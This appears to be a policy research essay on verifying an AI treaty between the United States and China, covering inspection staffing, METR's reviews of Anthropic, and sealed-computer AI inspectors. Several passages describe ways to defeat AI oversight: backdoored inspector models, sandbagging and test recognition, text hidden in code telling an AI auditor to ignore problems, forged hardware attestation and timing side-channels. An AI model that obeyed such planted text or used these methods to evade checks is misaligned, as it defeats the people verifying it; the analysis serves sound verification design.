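An inspection agreement would also have to settle who employs the inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international organisation 5% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time.

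One proposal would create a new organisation for a future AI treaty with many members. Its main task would be to continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports, cloud computing use and data volunteered by companies. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important datacenters, and would visit others when the monitoring data looked unusual or a member asked. An unexplained surge in computing could also trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. Members of past treaties have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspected country had a powerful ally.

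An automatic trigger for inspections would help Washington and Beijing even though they readily accuse each other. An inspection that followed from a formula would be less insulting than one that followed from an accusation, and the host could admit the inspectors without seeming to give in to a threat. But the formula would have to tolerate a fair amount of unusual activity. If each of 99 large datacenters did something unusual once a month for innocent reasons, a formula that flagged every such event would trigger almost 1,200 inspections a year.

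The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. At that rate, the 99 datacenter sites that Epoch AI covers would need only about 230 inspections a year. Inspections might need to be more frequent, however, because a recursion could make a great deal of progress in six months. Weekly visits to each site would take about 5,100 inspections a year, more than the IAEA carries out worldwide, which is a good reason to rely on instruments for most of the work.

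Staffing may be harder than either figure suggests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. The best inspectors would get constant offers from the companies they inspected. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already offered a job to one co-author of METR's study of the company while the project was under way. The researcher declined, and METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to step aside.

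Inspectors would also have to keep relearning their job. Procedures for chemical weapons inspections have changed little since 1997, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months. The two countries would have to renegotiate what inspectors may see about as often as companies changed their methods, and either country could use each renegotiation to stall.

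### Four problems with watching a rival

The AI Frontiers commentary on MAIM's "observability problem" raises four concerns about how well rivals can monitor each other, and inspections would help with some more than others.

Spies mostly watch chips, compute and datacenters, but better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter just as much. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress did not come from faster growth in training compute. A foreign inspector who counted only chips would have seen nothing unusual in the year that Anthropic's research sped up. Inspections address this problem only if they include code, interviews or the company's own test results, which are what a rival least wants to show.

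Another difficulty is that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival understood what had happened. The commentary treats a takeoff in hours or days as a serious possibility, and inspections would achieve almost nothing in that case. If takeoff lasts months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, permanent instruments could give useful warning, but someone would still have to interpret the readings and persuade a president to believe them.

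AI development is also spread over many organisations. According to the commentary, there are at least a dozen laboratories in the United States, some with several sites, and more in Europe. Inspections would help a good deal with this problem, because a chip register covers every owner and inspectors can use it to decide where to look. Inspections would help less if developers learned to do dangerous work on small, scattered clusters.

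The commentary's last objection is that spying itself raises tensions. Information about how close a rival is to superintelligence may also help the spying state get there first, and a state that discovers spies in its laboratories can't be sure which purpose they served. Inspections approved by both governments could replace some of this spying. They would also make it harder for a state to hide its progress behind false reports, another danger the commentary raises. But both governments would keep spying to learn about sites the inspectors had not seen, which is why Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six layers.

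### Reasons to refuse

The transparency-security trade-off that has limited other arms control is severe for AI, because the most revealing evidence is also the most valuable. An inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished product, whereas a missile inspector could not build a rocket just from knowing its length.

Inspections carry different risks for the United States and China. AI Frontiers describes security at American laboratories as lax and Chinese laboratories as probably much harder to infiltrate, partly because of their close ties to the state. Beijing may therefore already know much of what it would learn from inspections, while Washington would learn a lot. But American companies have more technology worth stealing, so each government has its own reason to think the other would benefit more.

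Military work makes refusal even more likely. The operator of a datacenter that processes intelligence data for an army can't explain the workload to that army's main opponent. The two countries could exempt such sites from inspection, but an exempt site would be the obvious place for a secret recursion. They could instead move military computing into a few separate buildings and agree on a limit to the number of chips there. Inspectors would count the chips but not ask about their use, so a known amount of computing would remain unchecked.

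Declarations would also give a rival the locations of possible targets. Baker and colleagues think governments could tolerate this, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They add that deterrence and shielding could reduce the danger. Under MAIM, however, shielding a datacenter might break the no-fortification understanding. The locations matter fairly little, because anyone can find the largest datacenters in public databases. A saboteur would gain far more from what inspectors learned inside.

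If a host refuses an inspection or can't explain an odd reading, the other side need not go straight to an attack. Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses, from asking for clarification and investigating one site more closely to demanding a temporary shutdown or imposing partial penalties. These steps would suit MAIM because they give a worried government options to try before sabotage. They also take time, which a guilty host would use to its advantage.

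### What METR could establish with a company's consent

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its work more than most developers have, so METR's reviews give some idea of what an inspector can learn from a cooperative host. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR assessed the company's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR had access to some unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim.

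Anthropic's next report, in August, also covered misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the internal version of the report but no wider access. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

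This review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected later ones to go deeper. The next one, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), did so. It was published in November and drew on METR's 11 weeks inside the company. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research, which the company had denied. Because the two reviews addressed different questions, comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the extra access helped. Still, working inside the company let METR challenge a specific claim about the pace of research, which it could not have done using satellite images.

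Anthropic kept considerable control throughout. It could have vetoed the October review but didn't, and it removed nothing from the text. In November it could redact unpublished information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from the public because it might have helped competitors speed up their research. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word for much of what it found, which a rival government would be much less willing to do. Anthropic has since said that it will give six METR staff access like that of its own employees, but it can end this arrangement too.

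Besides redacting information, a hostile state could prepare its staff for interviews, show inspectors an older model, or move the sensitive work before the inspectors arrived. It could also exploit evaluators' use of missing evidence. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) bases its assessment of AI agents on benchmarks, open-ended challenges, information from the companies and "noteworthy absences of evidence", among other things. The fact that nobody has seen a dangerous ability is somewhat reassuring when a company is reasonably open, but it means very little when a government is hiding its best model.

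METR's difficulties don't fully apply to a treaty, because misalignment is among the hardest things an inspector could be asked to rule out. Inspectors under MAIM might only have to show that a datacenter was not running an intelligence recursion. They would still need to establish how people and machines do research there, which is much harder than counting the chips in the building.

Compute is easier to verify than a model's abilities because it is physical. A chip is in one place at a time, it uses electricity, and inspectors can compare its declared work with the total it could have done, whereas abilities have no such total. A tester can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a model may fail a test because the test is poor, because it is deliberately underperforming, or because it lacks software that its owner could add later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists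 among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Its engineers face this uncertainty despite having full access to the models and strong reasons to resolve it.

An agreement would be easier to check if it limited computing. For instance, each country might promise to use no more than a tenth of its chips for AI agents doing AI research. Inspectors could verify the total number of chips with registers and visits, and use meters and taps to rule out some false declarations. But they would probably have to read what an agent was writing to tell whether it was improving the next model or fixing a customer's website, and neither government is likely to let the other's engineers do that.

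## Inspections carried out by AI systems

If an AI system could inspect the code in each government's laboratories, neither government would have to let foreign engineers read it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the system's verdict might reveal only whether a facility is creating new destabilising models. They prefer it to human inspectors, who can learn or leak secrets unintentionally. An AI inspector could also be shut down after the inspection, whereas an engineer would remember what she saw and her government would want to hear about it.

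### From an agreed question to a one-word verdict

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives AI inspections a single paragraph, so most of the detail has to come from computer scientists who work on similar problems between companies. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe a scheme in which an AI model acts as a go-between for two parties that do not trust each other. Between two governments, it would work roughly like this:

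1. The governments agree on a model, the exact question it will answer, the material it may read and the answers it may give.
2. They load the model onto a sealed computer at the site, and both check that the computer is running the agreed software.
3. The host feeds in its code and logs. The computer has no connection to the outside.
4. The model works through the material and answers "compliant" or "not compliant". A separate filter blocks any other output.
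5. The governments release the verdict and cut the power, so that the computer's memory loses everything the model has read.

In the strictest version that Shumailov and colleagues imagine, the parties X-ray the hardware, compare it with the blueprints and run it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted. Under MAIM, an AI inspector might check whether AI agents at a site can start training a new model without a person's approval.

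### A trial on 21 codebases

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a prototype and tested it on the published code of 21 computer science projects, treating the code as secret. One AI agent had a research paper and could ask true-or-false questions of a second agent, the auditor, which could read the code. The auditor could reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The first agent had to decide from these replies whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether it had probably produced the paper's results.

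When the agent had the right paper, 37 of the 42 answers were "yes", and Rowstron thought the other five also looked correct. When it had a paper picked at random from the other projects, all 42 were "no". These results are encouraging because comparing code with a paper is much like comparing it with a government's declaration. The auditor also found that Rowstron's own draft described limits on questions, but the code did not yet contain those limits.

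The prototype was less consistent on questions that required judgement. Rowstron also asked it whether each codebase was complete and tested, whether a programmer would call it production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. These questions concern only the code, so switching the paper should not have affected the answers, yet 18 of the 63 changed. In one case the prototype judged a project complete, although another AI tool with full access found that its source files were empty skeletons.

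Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. At 85 minutes each, the roughly 5,100 inspections needed to check 99 datacenter sites every week for a year would take about 7,300 hours, which one computer could manage. The audited projects were all 26 megabytes or smaller, and a leading laboratory has far more code, but computing time is still unlikely to be the obstacle. Rowstron only simulated the sealed computer and sent the code to Google's Gemini 3 over the internet, so the trial did not test secrecy.

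### How much a verdict gives away

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A one-word verdict reveals at most one bit, and usually less. If both governments already think a site is 95% likely to be compliant, the verdict reveals about 0.29 bits on average (−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05), because it will probably confirm what they expected.

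Several questions reveal much more than one, especially if the inspecting state can choose each question after hearing the previous answer. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so ten answers can pick out one employee from a list of a thousand. Rowstron therefore limits the number of questions, for example to 40 in a session. With four possible replies, each answer reveals at most two bits, so the session reveals at most 80 bits.

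| What leaves the site | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no verdict | 1 bit |
| One verdict, released at any minute in a 64-minute window | 7 bits |
| One yes-or-no verdict a week for a year | 52 bits |
| 40 replies, each with four possible values | 80 bits |

How much 80 bits can reveal depends on the secret. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it would take 200 billion sessions. But a developer's best ideas can take far fewer bits to describe than its models. If a rival wants to know which of eight options the developer chose for each of its main design decisions, each decision takes three yes-or-no questions, so 40 honest answers would reveal 13 decisions.

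The time at which an AI inspector finishes can leak information, because someone could tamper with the inspector so that it finishes early or late depending on what it finds. If the rival can time the verdict to the minute within a 64-minute window, the delay carries six bits, six times as much information as the verdict itself. Error messages can leak information in the same way. The host can prevent both leaks by holding every result until a fixed time and reporting a crash as an ordinary "unsure". Rowstron suggests a constant delay, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not implement it.

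The host is best protected if the two governments agree on one narrow question in advance, so that it knows what each bit of the answer is about. The inspecting state would prefer to ask follow-up questions, because a single answer is easier to get wrong or to rig. The same trade-off between transparency and security limits other inspections, but with an AI system the governments can bargain over how many bits it may report instead of whether a foreign inspector may enter the building.

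Brief inspection reports can also harm an innocent host. If an AI inspector raised false alarms 2% of the time, weekly checks at 99 sites would produce about 100 false accusations a year, with no explanation. To address this, Rowstron's design has the auditor write a full account of its reasoning that only the host can decrypt. A falsely accused host could publish the account, or show it to a mediator, if it were willing to give up the secrets it contains to clear its name.

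### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. A radiation detector can confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the same measurements can reveal the warhead's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement and displays only a green or red light. An AI inspector would do the same for code, examining all of it and reporting only whether it passed.

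*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains that a device for inspecting warheads has to satisfy both sides. The host needs to know that the device leaks nothing, which the paper calls certification. The inspecting state needs to know that the results are genuine even though the host has probably had possession of the device, which the paper calls authentication. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the inspector could cheat by stealing secret data, and the host could cheat by rigging the device so that harmless objects pass as warheads.

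*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser et al., 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording the secret at all, and explains it with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match, so he can be fairly confident that the tenth does too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out that number because he never saw how many marbles were already in the buckets.

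With warheads, neutron counts replace the marbles. The host secretly loads two detectors with the negative image of a genuine warhead, and the inspector chooses which detector to use on the genuine warhead and which on the object being tested. A host with a fake could load one detector to match it, but there is only a 50% chance that the inspector will use that detector on the fake. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. A fake has about a 3% chance of passing all five rounds.

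In the original simulations, the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) then demonstrated the method with real neutrons and non-electronic detectors, confirming that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

AI inspections could use random selection, as warhead inspections do. If the host supplied ten inspection computers, one of them rigged, and the inspecting state took apart nine chosen at random before using the tenth, it would have a 90% chance of taking apart the rigged one. Comparison with a known object is harder to adapt. Two warheads of the same type should match, but a research laboratory changes its code every day, so there is no approved copy to compare it with. Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs also need an exact statement to prove,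 and "this code does not automate AI research" is not exact enough. Rowstron, like Shumailov and colleagues, therefore turns to AI models, whose judgements come with weaker guarantees.

### A sealed computer in the host's building

Taking a computer apart helps only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged part. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody can currently rule out hidden circuits in a chip with millions of tiny transistors. They therefore built their warhead checker from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and capacitors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them carry the sensitive signal. In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium while showing only the neutron counts in two agreed time windows.

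An AI model needs chips with tens of billions of transistors, far more than inspectors could check, but the output filter could be simple enough to check. If the computer sat in a metal cage and its only outgoing wire led to a red and a green lamp, the host could protect most of its secrets with parts that its own technicians had tested. It could also keep the computer and destroy it after the inspection, which would cost very little compared with a datacenter. The inspecting state has the harder task of making sure that the complicated chip running the model has produced a genuine answer.

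Chipmakers offer a partial solution by building a secret key into some processors, which use it to sign a fingerprint of the software they are running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used this feature to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, without Google seeing the questions or the testers seeing the model. The technique has improved considerably since the British pilot in 2024, which used GPT-2, a long-outdated model, and five rows of test data.

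The November 2026 test still relied heavily on goodwill. The outside testers agreed to proceed even though they could not inspect some of the proprietary software Gemini used. Google supplied the building, that software and the service that confirmed the seal was genuine. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the computer's host and the chip's manufacturer work together. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have to believe that an American laboratory and an American chipmaker would not cooperate against it during an inspection in Texas. It would also have to let an American chip read Chinese secrets during an inspection near Beijing, though the cage and lamps should make that easier to accept.

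Physical access is a more immediate problem. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the traffic. It cost under $1,000 and used mostly second-hand equipment, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The processor encrypts this traffic, but in a repetitive way that allowed them to extract the secret key on Intel machines. They could then forge proof that a machine was running sealed software, and pass Nvidia's check while running the work unprotected.

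Intel and AMD do not count this as a flaw, because they design the feature for customers who trust the building's operator. Inspectors cannot rely on that trust, because the operator is the party they are inspecting. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places, which would mean guarding the inspection computer around the clock. The governments would therefore have to build and staff a jointly guarded room for the sealed hardware before the first inspection.

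Software is easier to check because engineers can write a mathematical proof that a program has a particular property, such as never crashing on any input, and another program can check every step. Writing these proofs for large programs has traditionally taken experts years, but AI models can now do some of the work. Machine-checked proofs suit rivals unusually well because Chinese engineers could use their own proof checker on a proof written by an American AI, without trusting whoever wrote it. The two governments could ask for a proof that the inspection software only ever sends out one of two words.

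However, a proof covers only the specific claim proved. A proof that the inspection software leaks nothing would not protect against a device soldered to the computer's memory or show that the AI model inside had reached the right conclusion.

It is becoming possible to use larger AI models as inspectors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips extend the protection of confidential computing to the links between several processors, so the inspector no longer has to fit on one. Commercial use is limited so far. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google and Amazon sell confidential computing but do not offer it through their main services for running AI models.

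### Showing the inspector the real records

Even if the model and its hardware work as intended, the model can assess only what the host gives it. In Rowstron's scheme, the host first commits to a fingerprint of every file, so it cannot alter a file during the audit. But the fingerprints don't show that these files are the programs running on the datacenter's chips, or that the host has included every program. A government with advanced AI could probably use it to generate months of convincing but false logs.

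Even with an AI inspector, the inspecting state would need chip counts, power meters and network taps to tie the records to the machines. The AI would make those instruments more useful, because a host might let an AI on a sealed computer read a complete network tap recording that it would never show to a foreign engineer. But technicians from both countries would have to install the taps beforehand. Installing them probably takes more cooperation than any other requirement of an AI inspection, and using an AI inspector does little to reduce that need.

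### A model that both sides can trust

A developer could train a model to answer "compliant" whenever its input contained a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for such backdoors. In a dispute between two governments, that check would be one of the hardest parts of the inspection.

Researchers have tools that translate parts of a model's internal activity into terms people can read, which might expose a crude backdoor. But nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works, so finding nothing suspicious would not prove that the model was honest. A government examining a model built by its rival would also know less than the developer about how the model was trained.

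The host state and the inspecting state face different risks from a disloyal AI inspector. If the model is securely isolated and can output only a verdict, it cannot leak anything beyond that verdict, so the host can accept a model it does not fully trust. The inspecting state has no such protection, because a model loyal to the host could falsely report compliance. A natural bargain would be for the inspecting state to supply the model and the host to control what information leaves the inspection system.

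Even with that bargain, the inspecting state could build a model that falsely reported a violation when the state wanted an excuse to attack. It could also make the model secretly answer a different question, such as whether the site's AI was better than its own. Someone with a $1,000 device might steal the model while it was in the rival's building, so the inspecting state would be unlikely to send its best one.

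Publishing the inspection model would avoid the theft problem and let both governments study it for as long as they liked. It would also let the host practice deceiving it. Suppose, for illustration, that each way of disguising a forbidden project has a 0.5% chance of fooling the inspector. A host that tried 1,000 disguises on its own copy would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that worked. Shumailov and colleagues accept that open models make such preparation easier.

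The governments could approve ten models and draw one by lot on the day of the inspection, so the host would need a disguise that worked against most of them. This might help less than it seems to, because models trained on similar data tend to have similar weaknesses. The governments would also have to vet ten models instead of one.

An easier trick is to hide text in the code that instructs the AI inspector to ignore problems. Rowstron sees no way to keep an auditor from reading such text, because it has to read the files to do its job. The defence is to make the host sign a record of everything the auditor saw, which preserves the evidence. That might deter a company, because a court could demand to see the record. Under MAIM, the host would keep the record itself and no court could order it to hand the record over, and a hidden recursion might be finished before anyone asked to see it.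 Scher and Thiergart think AI systems would need to become more robust to such manipulation before governments could use them for verification.

### Agreeing on the rule

The governments could solve all of these problems and still disagree about what the inspector should look for. In Rowstron's trial, the answers were reliable when the question was fairly factual but inconsistent when it called for judgement. Whether a laboratory's research is "fully autonomous" is a question of judgement. Whether any training run in the past month started without a recorded human approval is a more factual question, but a host could satisfy a rule requiring approval by paying a clerk to approve every run.

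Glaser and colleagues describe the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. Once the parties agree on the measurable properties a warhead must have, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues treat choosing a rule as a separate problem from verification, because a state can follow a technical rule exactly and still defeat its purpose. One attraction of an AI inspector is that it could apply a looser rule written in ordinary language, but its errors would then be harder to predict and disputes over its verdicts harder to settle.

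When a question has an exact answer, the model may do better to write a conventional program that checks it. Shumailov and colleagues asked an older Google model to judge whether 1,000 random graphs had valid colourings, with no two connected points sharing a colour. It was right only 35% of the time, but it did better when it wrote code to check them. Today's models are much more capable, but using a program still has the advantage that both governments can read it before it runs.

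Before an AI inspector could give its first verdict, the two governments would have to agree on the question, the model, the guards, the instruments and the number of bits. Each choice could favour one side, and a government that wanted to delay could object to any of them. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger bottleneck in their test than the extra computing, even though the organisations involved were trying to help each other. An AI inspector would replace a foreign engineer in the room, but engineers and lawyers from both countries would still have to spend months designing it together.

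### Whether it would arrive in time

AI Frontiers objects that MAIM should not depend on a tool that does not exist and may not exist until AI has passed the critical thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They call AI verifiers "speculative but increasingly plausible" and suggest that they could help in the far future, when AI development is less centralised or needs less compute. Until then, MAIM would rely on spying and whatever inspections people could carry out.

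In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart guessed that it would take one to four years, or until between late 2025 and late 2028, to develop a way for AI to do sensitive work and release only a harmless result. They rated its feasibility as medium. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, March 2028, falls within that range. The tests by Rowstron and by Trask and colleagues suggest that the estimate was reasonable for the reading and the software. The hardware is further behind, because the attack by Chuang and colleagues works on current processors and Intel has indicated that it can't fix them with an update.

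The history of warhead verification is less encouraging. Glaser and colleagues presented their idea in 2012, and in 2026 Kowitt and colleagues were still demonstrating a proof of concept and left the certification procedure to future work. Progress was slow mainly because the treaties of the period counted missiles and bombers, so no government urgently needed to look inside a warhead. Physics was a lesser obstacle. Scientists in different countries kept working on the problem, and a group at the China Institute of Atomic Energy has built on the American research with a method that uses deep learning. Chinese and American researchers could likewise start work on AI inspectors before their governments agreed to use them.

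AI systems may not become good enough to detect automated AI research until about the time such research becomes possible. To judge whether a leading laboratory is automating its research, an inspector has to understand that research, and a model that understands it well enough may be close to being able to do it. The inspector could probably be somewhat weaker than the AI it checks, because reading code with a specific question in mind is easier than inventing the next model. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that their methods would work against a superintelligent AI.

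Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing early on the parts that do not depend on the model, such as the guarded room, the lamps and the taps, and by starting with a modest model that answers a simple question. They could install better models as AI improved, but each replacement would have to be vetted again, and the stronger the model, the less confident either side could be of having found everything hidden inside it.
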